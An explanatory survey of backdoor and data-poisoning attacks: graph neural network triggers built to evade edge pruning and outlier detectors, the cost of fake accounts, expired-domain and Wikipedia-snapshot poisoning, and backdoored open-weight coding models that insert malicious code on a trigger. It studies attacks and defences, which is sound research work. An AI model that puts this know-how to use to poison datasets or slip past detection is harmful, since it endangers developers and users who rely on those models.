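| Node | Features | Similarity to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | |
| First neighbour | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Second neighbour | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.82 |
| Trigger node | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

Only the trigger node has the fifth keyword. If a layer of the network averages the paper's features with those of its neighbours, the paper's fifth value becomes 1/4. When the defender deletes every edge with a similarity below 0.4, the trigger node loses its link and the paper's fifth value returns to 0.

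The attacker can respond by giving the trigger node the features 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Its similarity to the paper is now 0.67, so the defender keeps the edge, and the fifth value is again 1/4. A defender who raised the threshold to 0.7 would delete this edge, but would also delete the edge to the first ordinary neighbour.

### UGBA: fewer nodes and similar features

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* introduced both this defence and an attack, UGBA, designed to survive it. The researchers first measured how many nodes earlier attacks had to poison in OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer-science papers linked by citations. The triggers had three nodes. Two of the attacks used fixed random subgraphs, one with features sampled from real nodes and one with features drawn from a normal distribution fitted to them. The third was GTA, which generates a different trigger for each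 node. These were the attack success rates:

| Poisoned nodes | Random subgraph, sampled features | Random subgraph, generated features | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

The largest count is only 1.4% of all nodes, but it equals at least 14% of the number of nodes with genuine labels.

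Pruning the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity cut GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4% with 2,400 poisoned nodes. Also discarding the labels of the nodes at either end of each pruned edge cut it to 0.04%. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The random subgraph with generated features withstood pruning alone better, with its success rate falling from 70.8% to 31.2%. (The 70.8% is lower than in the first test, although the settings were apparently the same.) GTA was the strongest of the three attacks and the easiest to remove, probably because it selected its features only for their effect on the prediction.

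#### Choosing the nodes

UGBA tries to reduce the number of poisoned nodes by choosing them more carefully. A random choice may include many nodes that are almost alike and teach the model little new. UGBA trains a graph neural network on the available labels, groups the nodes of each class other than the target by their representations, and scores each node by

$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\deg(v),$$

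where *h*ᵥ is the node's representation, *h*꜀ is the centre of its group, and deg(*v*) is its number of links. The first term favours typical nodes. The second avoids well-connected ones, whose false labels could affect many neighbours and lower clean accuracy. The paper says that UGBA selects the nodes with the highest scores, but this must be a slip, since those would be atypical nodes with many links.

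#### Keeping the edges similar

The second change is a constraint on the trigger. Every edge inside it, and the edge that attaches it to the poisoned node, should have a similarity of at least *T*. UGBA trains a trigger generator to mislead a stand-in model, with a penalty of

$$\max(0,\; T - \text{sim}(x,y))$$

for each edge that falls short. The right threshold depends on the network. To survive pruning, *T* had to exceed about 0.2 on PubMed, a network of medical papers, but 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, where ordinary neighbours are more alike.

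The researchers compared GTA and UGBA on four networks, again with three-node triggers. The success rates are averages over three types of graph neural network:

| Network | Poisoned nodes | GTA | GTA, edges pruned | UGBA | UGBA, edges pruned | UGBA, edges pruned and labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| PubMed | 40 | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
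| Flickr | 80 | 88.6% | 0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0% | 0.01% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

The 17.6% that remains for GTA on Cora may include little or no backdoor effect, since about 13% of Cora's papers belong to the target class anyway. The averages also include some unstable results. On Flickr, a network of linked images, pruning reduced UGBA's success rate against one of the three model types to 72%, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points over five runs.

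Without its similarity constraint, UGBA did far worse when the defender pruned edges and discarded labels. When it chose nodes at random, its success rate was lower and varied more between runs.

Enlarging the trigger beyond two nodes brought little benefit. On OGB-arxiv, with pruning and discarded labels, the success rate was 65% for one node, between 94% and 95% for two to four, and 89% for five. The drop at five nodes could be due to chance, but the defence showed no sign of catching four-node triggers more often than two-node ones. The similarity constraint had removed most of the evidence that this test could collect from each edge.

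Pruning does damage even when nobody has attacked the network. It lowered accuracy on clean data by about three percentage points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, though not on PubMed. On OGB-arxiv, the defender deletes tens of thousands of genuine links to remove the few hundred that the attacker added. In networks where dissimilar nodes normally link to each other, pruning would presumably do more damage and catch fewer of the attacker's links.

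### Similar neighbours can still be outliers

Cosine similarity stays the same when all the features in a list are multiplied by the same positive number. In the example of the paper and its neighbours, multiplying the disguised trigger node's features by ten gives 10, 10, 0, 0, 10. The similarity is still 0.67, but the fifth value for the paper rises from 0.25 to 2.5. An attacker constrained only by cosine similarity therefore has good reason to use large values, because they make the trigger more influential.

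Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA's triggers had this weakness. When they plotted node features on PubMed, the triggers from both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean data. They then tried a defence based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. An autoencoder usually reconstructs unusual patterns worse than common ones, so they discarded the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. GTA's success rate fell from 87% to 0% and UGBA's from 92% to 0%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The exact zeros may mean that the test counted every flagged input as a failed attack, since even a clean model would assign some nodes to the target class.

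Random subgraphs with realistic features lost almost none of their effect, but they had worked only about 30% of the time to begin with. One of these attacks attached the same trigger to every poisoned node, so the triggers appeared at the same point in the plot. The autoencoder scores how unusual each node is and may not detect that dozens of nodes are identical, which a search for duplicates would find immediately.

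Zhang and Dai's own attack, DPGBA, trains its trigger generator against a second network trained to distinguish trigger nodes from clean ones. They used only typical nodes as the clean examples, because the generator could otherwise have learned to imitate the outliers in real data. More natural triggers were less effective, so they added an objective that makes the poisoned nodes' representations similar to one another and to those of the target class.

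The table gives DPGBA's success rates against one standard type of graph neural network. GTA and UGBA scored 0% on all four networks after outlier removal.

| Network | Poisoned nodes | No defence | Outliers removed | Dissimilar edges pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 97.7% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| PubMed | 40 | 92.3% | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Flickr | 160 | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 95.6% | 93.2% | 90.4% |

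For the pruning test, Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity penalty to their attack, DPGBA. Natural-looking features were apparently not enough, because a node can be ordinary in the network as a whole and still be unlike a particular neighbour. They also poisoned twice as many nodes on Flickr as in the UGBA experiments and 3.5 times as many on OGB-arxiv. They do not report how DPGBA performs on OGB-arxiv with UGBA's 160 nodes, so natural-looking features may require poisoning more nodes.

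DPGBA's success rate also stayed at or above 90.9% against four other outlier detectors and a variant of one of them. But all of these methods detect general irregularities. In Cora, every genuine feature is 0 or 1, while DPGBA's generator produces arbitrary numbers and rounds only the edges. Unless the attacker rounds the features too, a defender could find the trigger nodes by checking for fractions.

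### Plausible values in implausible combinations

An attack can also avoid suspicious edges by not adding any edges. CGBA, a clean-label attack on node classification, uses changes to the poisoned nodes' features as its trigger. This leaves no added edges for pruning to remove, but the changed features can still make a node differ from its neighbours.

*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, March 2025) proposes three limits on such feature changes. The altered graph or node must have a minimum cosine similarity to the original. Each new value must lie within the range found in the data, and it must be of the right type, so an atomic number has to be a whole number. For graph classification, the paper's attack changes the features of a random 20% of the nodes and leaves all edges unchanged.

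These limits apply to each value separately and do not guarantee a sensible result. In Dong and colleagues' example, the features of each atom in a molecule are its atomic number, its valence and its position in two dimensions. The attack gives two atoms the same features. All the values are within range, but the two atoms now occupy the same point. The similarity limit in the main experiments was also loose, at 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the old and new features. For graph classification, the attack became noticeably less successful as this limit rose towards 0.99.

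Their attack on node classification changes 30% of a node's features and removes its links to dissimilar neighbours, which leaves few such links for a pruning defence to remove. However, the attacker must control existing links, which the UGBA researchers considered unrealistic because the attacker does not own the linked nodes.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is meant to make small triggers harmless without finding them, whereas the defences described so far look for something suspicious. The defender makes many random subsamples of a graph, has the model classify each one, and takes the most common answer. A small trigger is missing from many of the subsamples, so it cannot affect the model's answers for them.

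If each subsample keeps every node with probability *r*, it misses all *t* trigger nodes with probability (1 − *r*)ᵗ. The trigger can therefore change at most a share

$$\Delta = 1-(1-r)^t$$

of the votes. If the leading class wins a share *p*₁ of the votes on the clean graph and the runner-up wins *p*₂, the trigger cannot change the result as long as

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\Delta.$$

The guarantee stops at a certain trigger size because Δ grows with every additional node. This table applies the condition to a graph of 30 nodes:

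| Nodes kept | Average number left | Largest trigger covered, unanimous vote | Largest trigger covered, 80–20 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 13 nodes | 6 nodes |
| 10% | 3 | 6 nodes | 3 nodes |
| 20% | 6 | 3 nodes | 1 node |
| 60% | 18 | none | none |

The guarantee also holds for a backdoored model, whatever the trigger's features and however many training graphs the attacker poisoned. But it only ensures that the triggered graph gets the same answer as the clean one. To cover a six-node trigger, the defender would have to classify 30-node graphs from about three nodes at a time, which would often make the answer wrong with or without a trigger.

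Dong and colleagues tested a milder version that kept 60% of the nodes and set 40% of the remaining features to zero. By the condition above, it guarantees nothing even for a single altered node, so their results only measure how well the defence happened to work. The table gives the results for one type of graph neural network, before and after smoothing:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, fixed random subgraph | ASR, GTA | ASR, Dong and colleagues |
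|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 96.5% → 95.8% | 98% → 75% | 99% → 87% | 99% → 94% |
| PROTEINS (proteins) | 75.3% → 71.3% | 98% → 70% | 100% → 89% | 98% → 96% |
| Fingerprint | 82.8% → 79.8% | 94% → 70% | 98% → 88% | 99% → 96% |

Smoothing reduced clean accuracy in graph classification by 0.8 to 7.3 points across all three types of network. The attack by Dong and colleagues probably survived smoothing better because each altered node carries the signal by itself. An average molecule in the AIDS dataset would have four altered atoms, and the chance that a subsample misses all four is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. A trigger made of edges is more fragile, since an edge survives only if the subsample keeps both ends, which happens 36% of the time. Spreading a trigger over more nodes therefore makes it harder to remove by subsampling, even if it also gives other defences more to detect.

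### Triggers of the same size

Comparing attacks whose triggers have the same number of nodes separates the effect of size from that of appearance. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) made this comparison for graph classification, using four-node triggers and poisoning 5% of the training graphs. It measured visibility with an anomaly detector, SIGNET. The detector's AUC is the probability that a random poisoned graph gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

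| Attack | ASR, AIDS | AUC, AIDS | ASR, PROTEINS | AUC, PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random subgraph | 85.4% | 98.1% | 51.5% | 70.0% |
| GTA | 93.2% | 99.3% | 73.2% | 78.2% |
| Rarest small pattern in the data | 92.7% | 99.7% | 70.9% | 79.2% |
| Most common small pattern | 56.1% | 89.4% | 48.6% | 64.7% |
| DPSBA | 94.8% | 72.7% | 73.9% | 60.1% |

DPSBA is the paper's own attack. Like DPGBA, it trains a trigger generator against two networks that detect anomalies, one in structure and one in features. It is also a clean-label attack, and it poisons target-class graphs that are hard for a stand-in model to recognise.

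On AIDS, the AUC ranged from 73% to almost 100% at the same trigger size. If the anomaly scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a defender who accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 97% of GTA's poisoned graphs but only 21% of DPSBA's. Replacing the rarest pattern with the most common one also made the trigger harder to detect but removed much of its effect, as with trigger words that are common in clean text.

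According to Wang and colleagues, earlier attacks were easier to detect partly because they used false labels. When they repeated those attacks on AIDS with correct labels, the random subgraph's AUC fell from 98% to 61%, but its ASR also fell, from 85% to 37%. GTA's results changed very little, with an AUC of 98% and an ASR of 92%. SIGNET scores only the graph, not its label, so the lower AUC may come from inserting the trigger into graphs of a different class.

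DPSBA keeps the correct labels, so all the graphs it poisons come from the target class, and its poisoning ratio understates how much of that class it alters. Half of the 2,000 AIDS graphs are for training, so a 5% ratio means 50 poisoned graphs. The target class has only about 200 training graphs, so the attacker alters about a quarter of them. A defender who inspected the data class by class, as the spectral signatures defense does, would have a much larger proportion of poisoned graphs to detect in that class.

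DPSBA also gives up some effectiveness to stay hidden. Training against anomaly detectors lowered its ASR on PROTEINS from 91% to 74% and the AUC for detecting it from 90% to 60%. How well the attack hides depends on the detector too. On AIDS, OCGIN reached an AUC of 87% against the full attack, while GLocalKD scored 31%, meaning that it usually rated clean graphs as more suspicious than poisoned ones. The 31% contradicts a theorem in the same paper that no detector's AUC can fall below a limit that is always at least 50%. The theorem is wrong because the limit applies only to the best possible detector.

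#### Size and fit

Wang and colleagues also varied DPSBA's trigger from three to six nodes, and both the ASR and the AUC rose with size. So size does increase the risk of detection when the method of generating the trigger stays the same. They explain this with a simple average. If *M* of a graph's *N* nodes belong to the trigger, and their average features differ from those of the other nodes by an amount δ, the trigger shifts the average of the whole graph by

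$$\frac{M}{N}\,\delta.$$

Doubling the trigger's size has the same effect on this shift as doubling its difference from the data. In a graph of 30 nodes, two trigger nodes with δ = 10 shift the average by 0.67, while six with δ = 1 shift it by 0.2. A detector that relied on this average would find the two-node trigger more easily than the six-node one.

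## What does it cost to get poisoned material into the training data?

In an experiment, a researcher can add trigger nodes to a graph for free by editing a file. On a social network, each node may be a fake account that someone has to register, give a plausible profile and keep open until the training data are collected. One of UGBA's tests used 40 poisoned nodes with three-node triggers, which would require 120 such accounts.

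If the 40 poisoned nodes are real users, each must also accept a link from at least one fake account. If one user in five accepts, the attacker has to approach 200 people. An attacker who creates the 40 poisoned nodes too needs 160 accounts but no cooperation from strangers. However, those nodes need the target label, such as "genuine", and on a real network the platform decides who counts as genuine. The attacker would have to pass off 40 fake accounts as real people before training starts.

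Hiding the trigger from a defence that prunes links between dissimilar nodes takes more work, because each fake account has to resemble the person it links to and the attacker can't give all 120 accounts the same profile. The trigger also costs money each time it is used, unlike a patch of pixels, which can be added to a thousand pictures for free. A thousand separate three-node triggers take 3,000 accounts, unless one trigger can influence several users at once.

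### A simple cost model

Suppose that each account posts *k* items and that the platform removes a share *q* of the accounts before anyone collects the data. If removing an account also removes its posts, an attacker who wants *N* items in the training set needs about

$$A = \frac{N}{k(1-q)}$$

accounts. For *N* = 250, the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, with *k* = 5 and *q* = 0.5, that is 100 accounts.

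The formula gives an average, so an attacker with exactly 100 accounts would end up with fewer than 250 surviving items almost half the time. If the platform removes each account independently, the attacker needs about 117 accounts for a 95% chance of reaching 250. But platforms can also link accounts that, for example, registered at the same time or post similar text. In the extreme case, the platform removes the whole group or none of it, so the attacker ends up with 500 items half the time and nothing the other half. Adding accounts to the group does not improve these odds.

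Posting more from each account saves less than the formula suggests, because busy accounts attract attention. Going from 5 items per account to 25 would cut the number of accounts from 100 to 20 if *q* stayed at 0.5. If the extra activity raised *q* to 0.9, the attacker would need 100 accounts again.

A graph trigger is more fragile than a set of posts because all its nodes have to survive. With *q* = 0.5 and independent removals, all three accounts of a trigger survive only one time in eight. To end up with 40 complete triggers, the attacker would have to build 320, using 960 accounts and 320 target users. The survival rate of single accounts would suggest that only 240 accounts are needed. The estimate of 320 triggers is somewhat too high, since a trigger with a missing node may still have some effect.

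### What an account costs

Most platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent by text message, and sellers offer throwaway phone numbers that can receive it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced a daily price index for these numbers, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The sellers rely on SIM farms, which mass-produce fake accounts, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

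Verifying an account is very cheap. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of $0.08 on Facebook, $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 on Amazon. Prices were higher on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number. The typical price across the whole market is less clear. The Jerusalem Post puts it below $0.30, while the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index website gives about $0.50, with variation by service, country and demand. Verifying the 960 accounts for the graph attack would cost $480 even at $0.50 each, and about $77 at Facebook's average price.

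A verified account is not yet a useful one, however. Someone has to write a profile, post from the account and avoid the checks that come after registration. As an illustration, suppose this takes ten minutes per account at $15 an hour, or $2.50. For 250 surviving items and five items per account, the costs are:

| Share of accounts removed | Accounts needed | Verification at $0.10 each | Verification and labour |
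|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | $5 | $130 |
| 50% | 100 | $10 | $260 |
| 90% | 500 | $50 | $1,300 |
| 99% | 5,000 | $500 | $13,000 |

Labour makes up nearly all of the total in every row. Software can do much of this work, which would bring the last column closer to the one before it, but accounts that behave like software are probably easier to catch. The number of accounts depends mostly on the removal rate, and the step from 90% to 99% adds more accounts than all the earlier steps combined. In the second row, making verification ten times more expensive would add $90 to the attacker's bill, while raising the removal rate from 50% to 99% would add $12,740.

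The removal rates in the table are assumptions. A platform's own totals couldn't replace them, because a platform can't count the fake accounts it misses and so doesn't know the total number of fake accounts, which is the denominator of *q*. Timing also matters, because poisoned posts stay in a copy of the data even if the platform removes the account a day after the copy is made. An attacker who needs the same accounts later as a trigger would still lose them.

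### Links and attention from real users

Attackers can also buy engagement, which might help if the people who assemble a dataset only include popular posts. The Cambridge index's website cites a NATO research centre's finding that €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a like costs a tenth of a euro cent and a comment costs five cents.

Paying for a text message doesn't get a fake account any links to real users, and its price is a very poor guide to what those links cost. Many methods for detecting Sybil accounts (many accounts under one person's control) rely on such links. Fake accounts can link to one another as densely as their owner likes, but they usually have few links to real people, so the group stands out as a cluster with a thin connection to the rest of the network. The attacker can add links to real people only by persuading more of them. In a graph backdoor,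 the trigger also influences the prediction through those links.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on other users' ratings, have long faced attackers who create fake profiles. Each profile needs its own account and counts as one poisoned sample. Researchers often state the size of such an attack as a percentage of users, so a 1% attack on a service with a million users would take 10,000 accounts. At Amazon's average price, verifying them would cost $1,200, not including the work of giving them a believable history of purchases or ratings.

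Most of these attacks have no trigger. They are meant to make the system recommend a product to everyone, or stop recommending it. They are useful evidence of how many accounts an attack can require, but poor evidence of how many samples a backdoor needs. Fake ratings compete with real ratings of the same product, so attacking a popular product takes more of them, while the poisoned samples for a backdoor with a rare trigger have no such competition.

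### Buying part of a dataset

On the open web, an attacker may not need accounts at all. Earlier research had mostly taken for granted that an attacker could get material into a large dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that for many image datasets an attacker could do this by buying expired web addresses.

Some image datasets are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million captions, each with the web address of its picture, and anyone training on it has to download the pictures. Some of the websites' domain names expire after the list is compiled. Whoever buys one of these domains can choose which pictures later downloaders receive from it, while the captions in the list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because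 the people who compiled the list and the people who use it see different pictures.

At prices from July 2023, control over at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 pictures, or roughly 0.15 cents each. They also worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of pictures:

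| Dataset | Year | Pictures | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Pictures for $1,000 (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
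| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, so an attacker can control a larger share of the pictures. But if a backdoor needs a fixed number of samples, such as the 300 pictures that Carlini and Terzis used, large datasets are cheaper to attack, because a single domain can host thousands of their pictures. In that case, $1,000 is not enough for PubFig and is hundreds of times more than enough for LAION-400M.

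A dataset can be vulnerable on the day of its release. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper, and they found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of it. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the data, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

#### The captions and the victims

The price of 0.15 cents applies to the cheapest pictures, but an attacker who wants to teach a model something in particular needs pictures with suitable captions. Carlini and colleagues looked for such captions in LAION-400M among domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of the pictures in their own copy of the dataset. A model trained on the whole copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. A second version of the attack, which aimed to make a safety filter reject a harmless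 picture, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The usable pictures cost up to $1 each, possibly several hundred times the price of the cheapest ones. Neither attack was a backdoor, since each targeted a specific picture and had no trigger. A backdoor might need more or fewer samples, but it would face the same restriction on captions.

An attacker who buys a domain also can't control who downloads the pictures. To find out how many people still download them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They returned an error message instead of a picture, but they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Conceptual Captions 3M had at least 29 downloads a month, while LAION-2B-en had about seven, partly because people tend to use smaller collections drawn from it. A company that made its own copy before the attacker bought the domains is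 safe, and the attacker has to keep paying for the domains while waiting for a victim.

They also checked whether somebody had already done this by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a sample of the millions of domains with changed pictures.

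### Editing an encyclopedia at the right moment

Wikipedia is free to edit, and its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But language-model developers train on Wikipedia snapshots that come out twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot process reaches that article, it stays in the snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia's snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about an hour. About 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than that. From these two findings, they estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would make it into a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of these Wikipedias were easier to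 poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

The 6.5% figure makes more sense as the survival rate of malicious edits than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, which is how the paper describes it. Poisoning that share would mean editing every article once, and earlier attacks needed far less. If we set 1 − *q* = 0.065 in the account model, an attacker needs about 3,850 edits for 250 to survive. At five edits per account, that requires roughly 770 accounts, all active within the day or so that a snapshot takes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would hinder an attacker, but their estimate accounts for neither. They based it entirely on past edits because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test.

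The rate would also depend on what the edit looks like. Several hundred words of gibberish in the middle of an article would probably disappear faster than the average bad edit, while a subtle change might last for months. An attacker could raise the rate by repeating an edit after someone had reverted it, or by choosing articles that few people watch.

### What dataset maintainers changed

The remedy for expired domains is to publish a cryptographic hash with each image's address. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the hash. The downloader computes the hash of the image it receives and discards the image if the hashes don't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking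 option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

This closes the route only for people who use the option, and using it can discard most of the pictures still online. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website shrinking its pictures to save space. Requiring matching hashes therefore means losing 62% of the available pictures to guard against an attack that nobody has yet seen. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a picture so that it still passes.

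PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all of the scripts people used to download these datasets ignored them. MMC4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. A hash also can't help if the attacker's material was on the page from the start, because the maintainer then records the hash of the poisoned version.

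For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, which would force an attacker to keep an edit in place for much longer. They also suggested holding each snapshot back and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of edits that are reverted from 50% to 90%, so an attacker would need to make five times as many edits to get the same number into the snapshot. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

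### Filters and duplicates

Developers who train on ordinary web pages don't use everything they find. A page has to be in the crawl, pass the filters for quality and safety, and differ enough from the other pages to survive deduplication, the removal of repeated text. If a page has probabilities *c*, *f* and *d* of getting through these steps, each given that it passed the ones before, an attacker who wants *N* documents in the training set has to publish about

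$$M = \frac{N}{c\,f\,d}.$$

With made-up values of 20%, 30% and 90%, an attacker would have to publish about 4,600 documents to get 250 into the training set. That is still a small number for a website owner, because pages cost almost nothing to add and can stay online for the next crawl. On a site where each account can post five documents, the attacker would need 920 accounts, even if the site removed none of the documents.

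Whether the documents pass or fail together may matter more than their individual probabilities of passing. If an attacker publishes 4,600 copies of the same text, deduplication may leave just one, regardless of the formula's estimate. Slightly different versions of a template can also be removed, because many deduplication methods catch near-duplicates. A quality filter is likely to treat similar documents alike, and a rule that excludes a website removes all of its pages. The attacker usually can't see this happen and may learn that the attack failed only when the model is released months later.

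Filtering can raise the poisoned share of the training data. Suppose a filter discards 90% of all web text but only half of the poisoned documents, because the attacker wrote them well. The poisoned share rises fivefold. This would help an attack whose success depends on that share, but an attack that depends on the number of poisoned documents would have half as many.

Carlini and colleagues also discuss trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would need to control many sites. But this defence conflicts with deduplication, which removes the repeated copies it relies on. A developer would have to decide which sources are independent and count them before removing the duplicates.

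### What cheap text changes

Language models have made poisoned documents almost free to write. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each would cost 42 cents. Hu and colleagues' attack on command-line agents used about 500,000 short documents, or roughly 100 million tokens, which would cost $100 to generate.

Language models have also made it easy to produce varied text, which weakens deduplication as an obstacle. Writing 4,600 distinct pages would once have taken a person months, and copying one page 4,600 times would have been pointless. A model can also write a separate profile for each of 120 fake accounts, so that each resembles the user it is meant to link to, and can keep up conversations with many people at once. This would save some of the $2.50 of labour per account.

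Placing the text has not become as cheap as producing it. If Hu and colleagues' documents had to be posted through accounts limited to five items each, and the platform removed half of the accounts, the attacker would need 200,000 accounts. Verification alone would cost $20,000 at ten cents per account, 200 times the cost of the text, and a platform would be much more likely to notice 200,000 new accounts than 100. Better text doesn't supply phone numbers, give an account a ten-year history or make a crawler visit a new website. It may help persuade real users to accept a link, but each of them still has to agree.

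### Publishing an altered model

An attacker can avoid all these obstacles by poisoning a model directly and publishing it. Many developers release the parameters, or weights, of their models, and anyone can train such an open-weight model further and upload the result. The victim is then in the situation Gu and colleagues described in 2017, in which someone else trained the model.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100 by training it on poisoned examples. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which cites The Register, ten examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine that used the code, and larger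 models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

Ten poisoned examples is far fewer than other experiments with similar aims have used. Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their hidden command with fewer than 750. But Paxton-Fear controlled the whole training process, and so could have left out clean data and repeated the same ten examples as often as necessary. An attacker who slips ten examples into someone else's dataset can do neither. Digital Trends doesn't mention a trigger or give a success rate. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* reports that Paxton-Fear called the result a real backdoor, but if the model wrote flawed code for everyone, it would be easier to notice than a model that did so only in response to a trigger.

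Other demonstrations did use a trigger. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models with LoRA. The models inserted potentially malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. The lowest price comes from a less reliable source, a blogger called slabb, who writes in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 on a 7-billion-parameter model that stole credentials when it received a particular phrase.

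None of these prices includes the cost of distribution. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) names altered copies of open models as one way for a backdoor to spread. flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that an altered copy is a new file with a new hash, so people who check that they have the original release are unaffected. That is true, but the check doesn't protect someone who wants a modified version, perhaps because it is smaller or better at a certain task, and has no original to compare it with.

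The attacker therefore has to make people want the altered model. They could build a reputation over months, make the model better at something useful, or take over an account that people already trust. None of the demonstrations measured what this would cost. The problem is similar to getting real users to accept links from fake accounts, except that one successful upload can reach many victims. As of July 2026, Semgrep knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

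Publishing a poisoned dataset is an intermediate case, in which the victim still does the training but the attacker has written all of the examples. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and altered models together as ways to make coding agents run malicious commands. Anyone who reads a poisoned dataset can see the poisoned examples. With an altered model, the defender may have only the weights, as *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes for an outside auditor. An attacker who publishes a model therefore avoids every check that relies on the training data and pays nothing for injection, but has to find users who will run a stranger's model.
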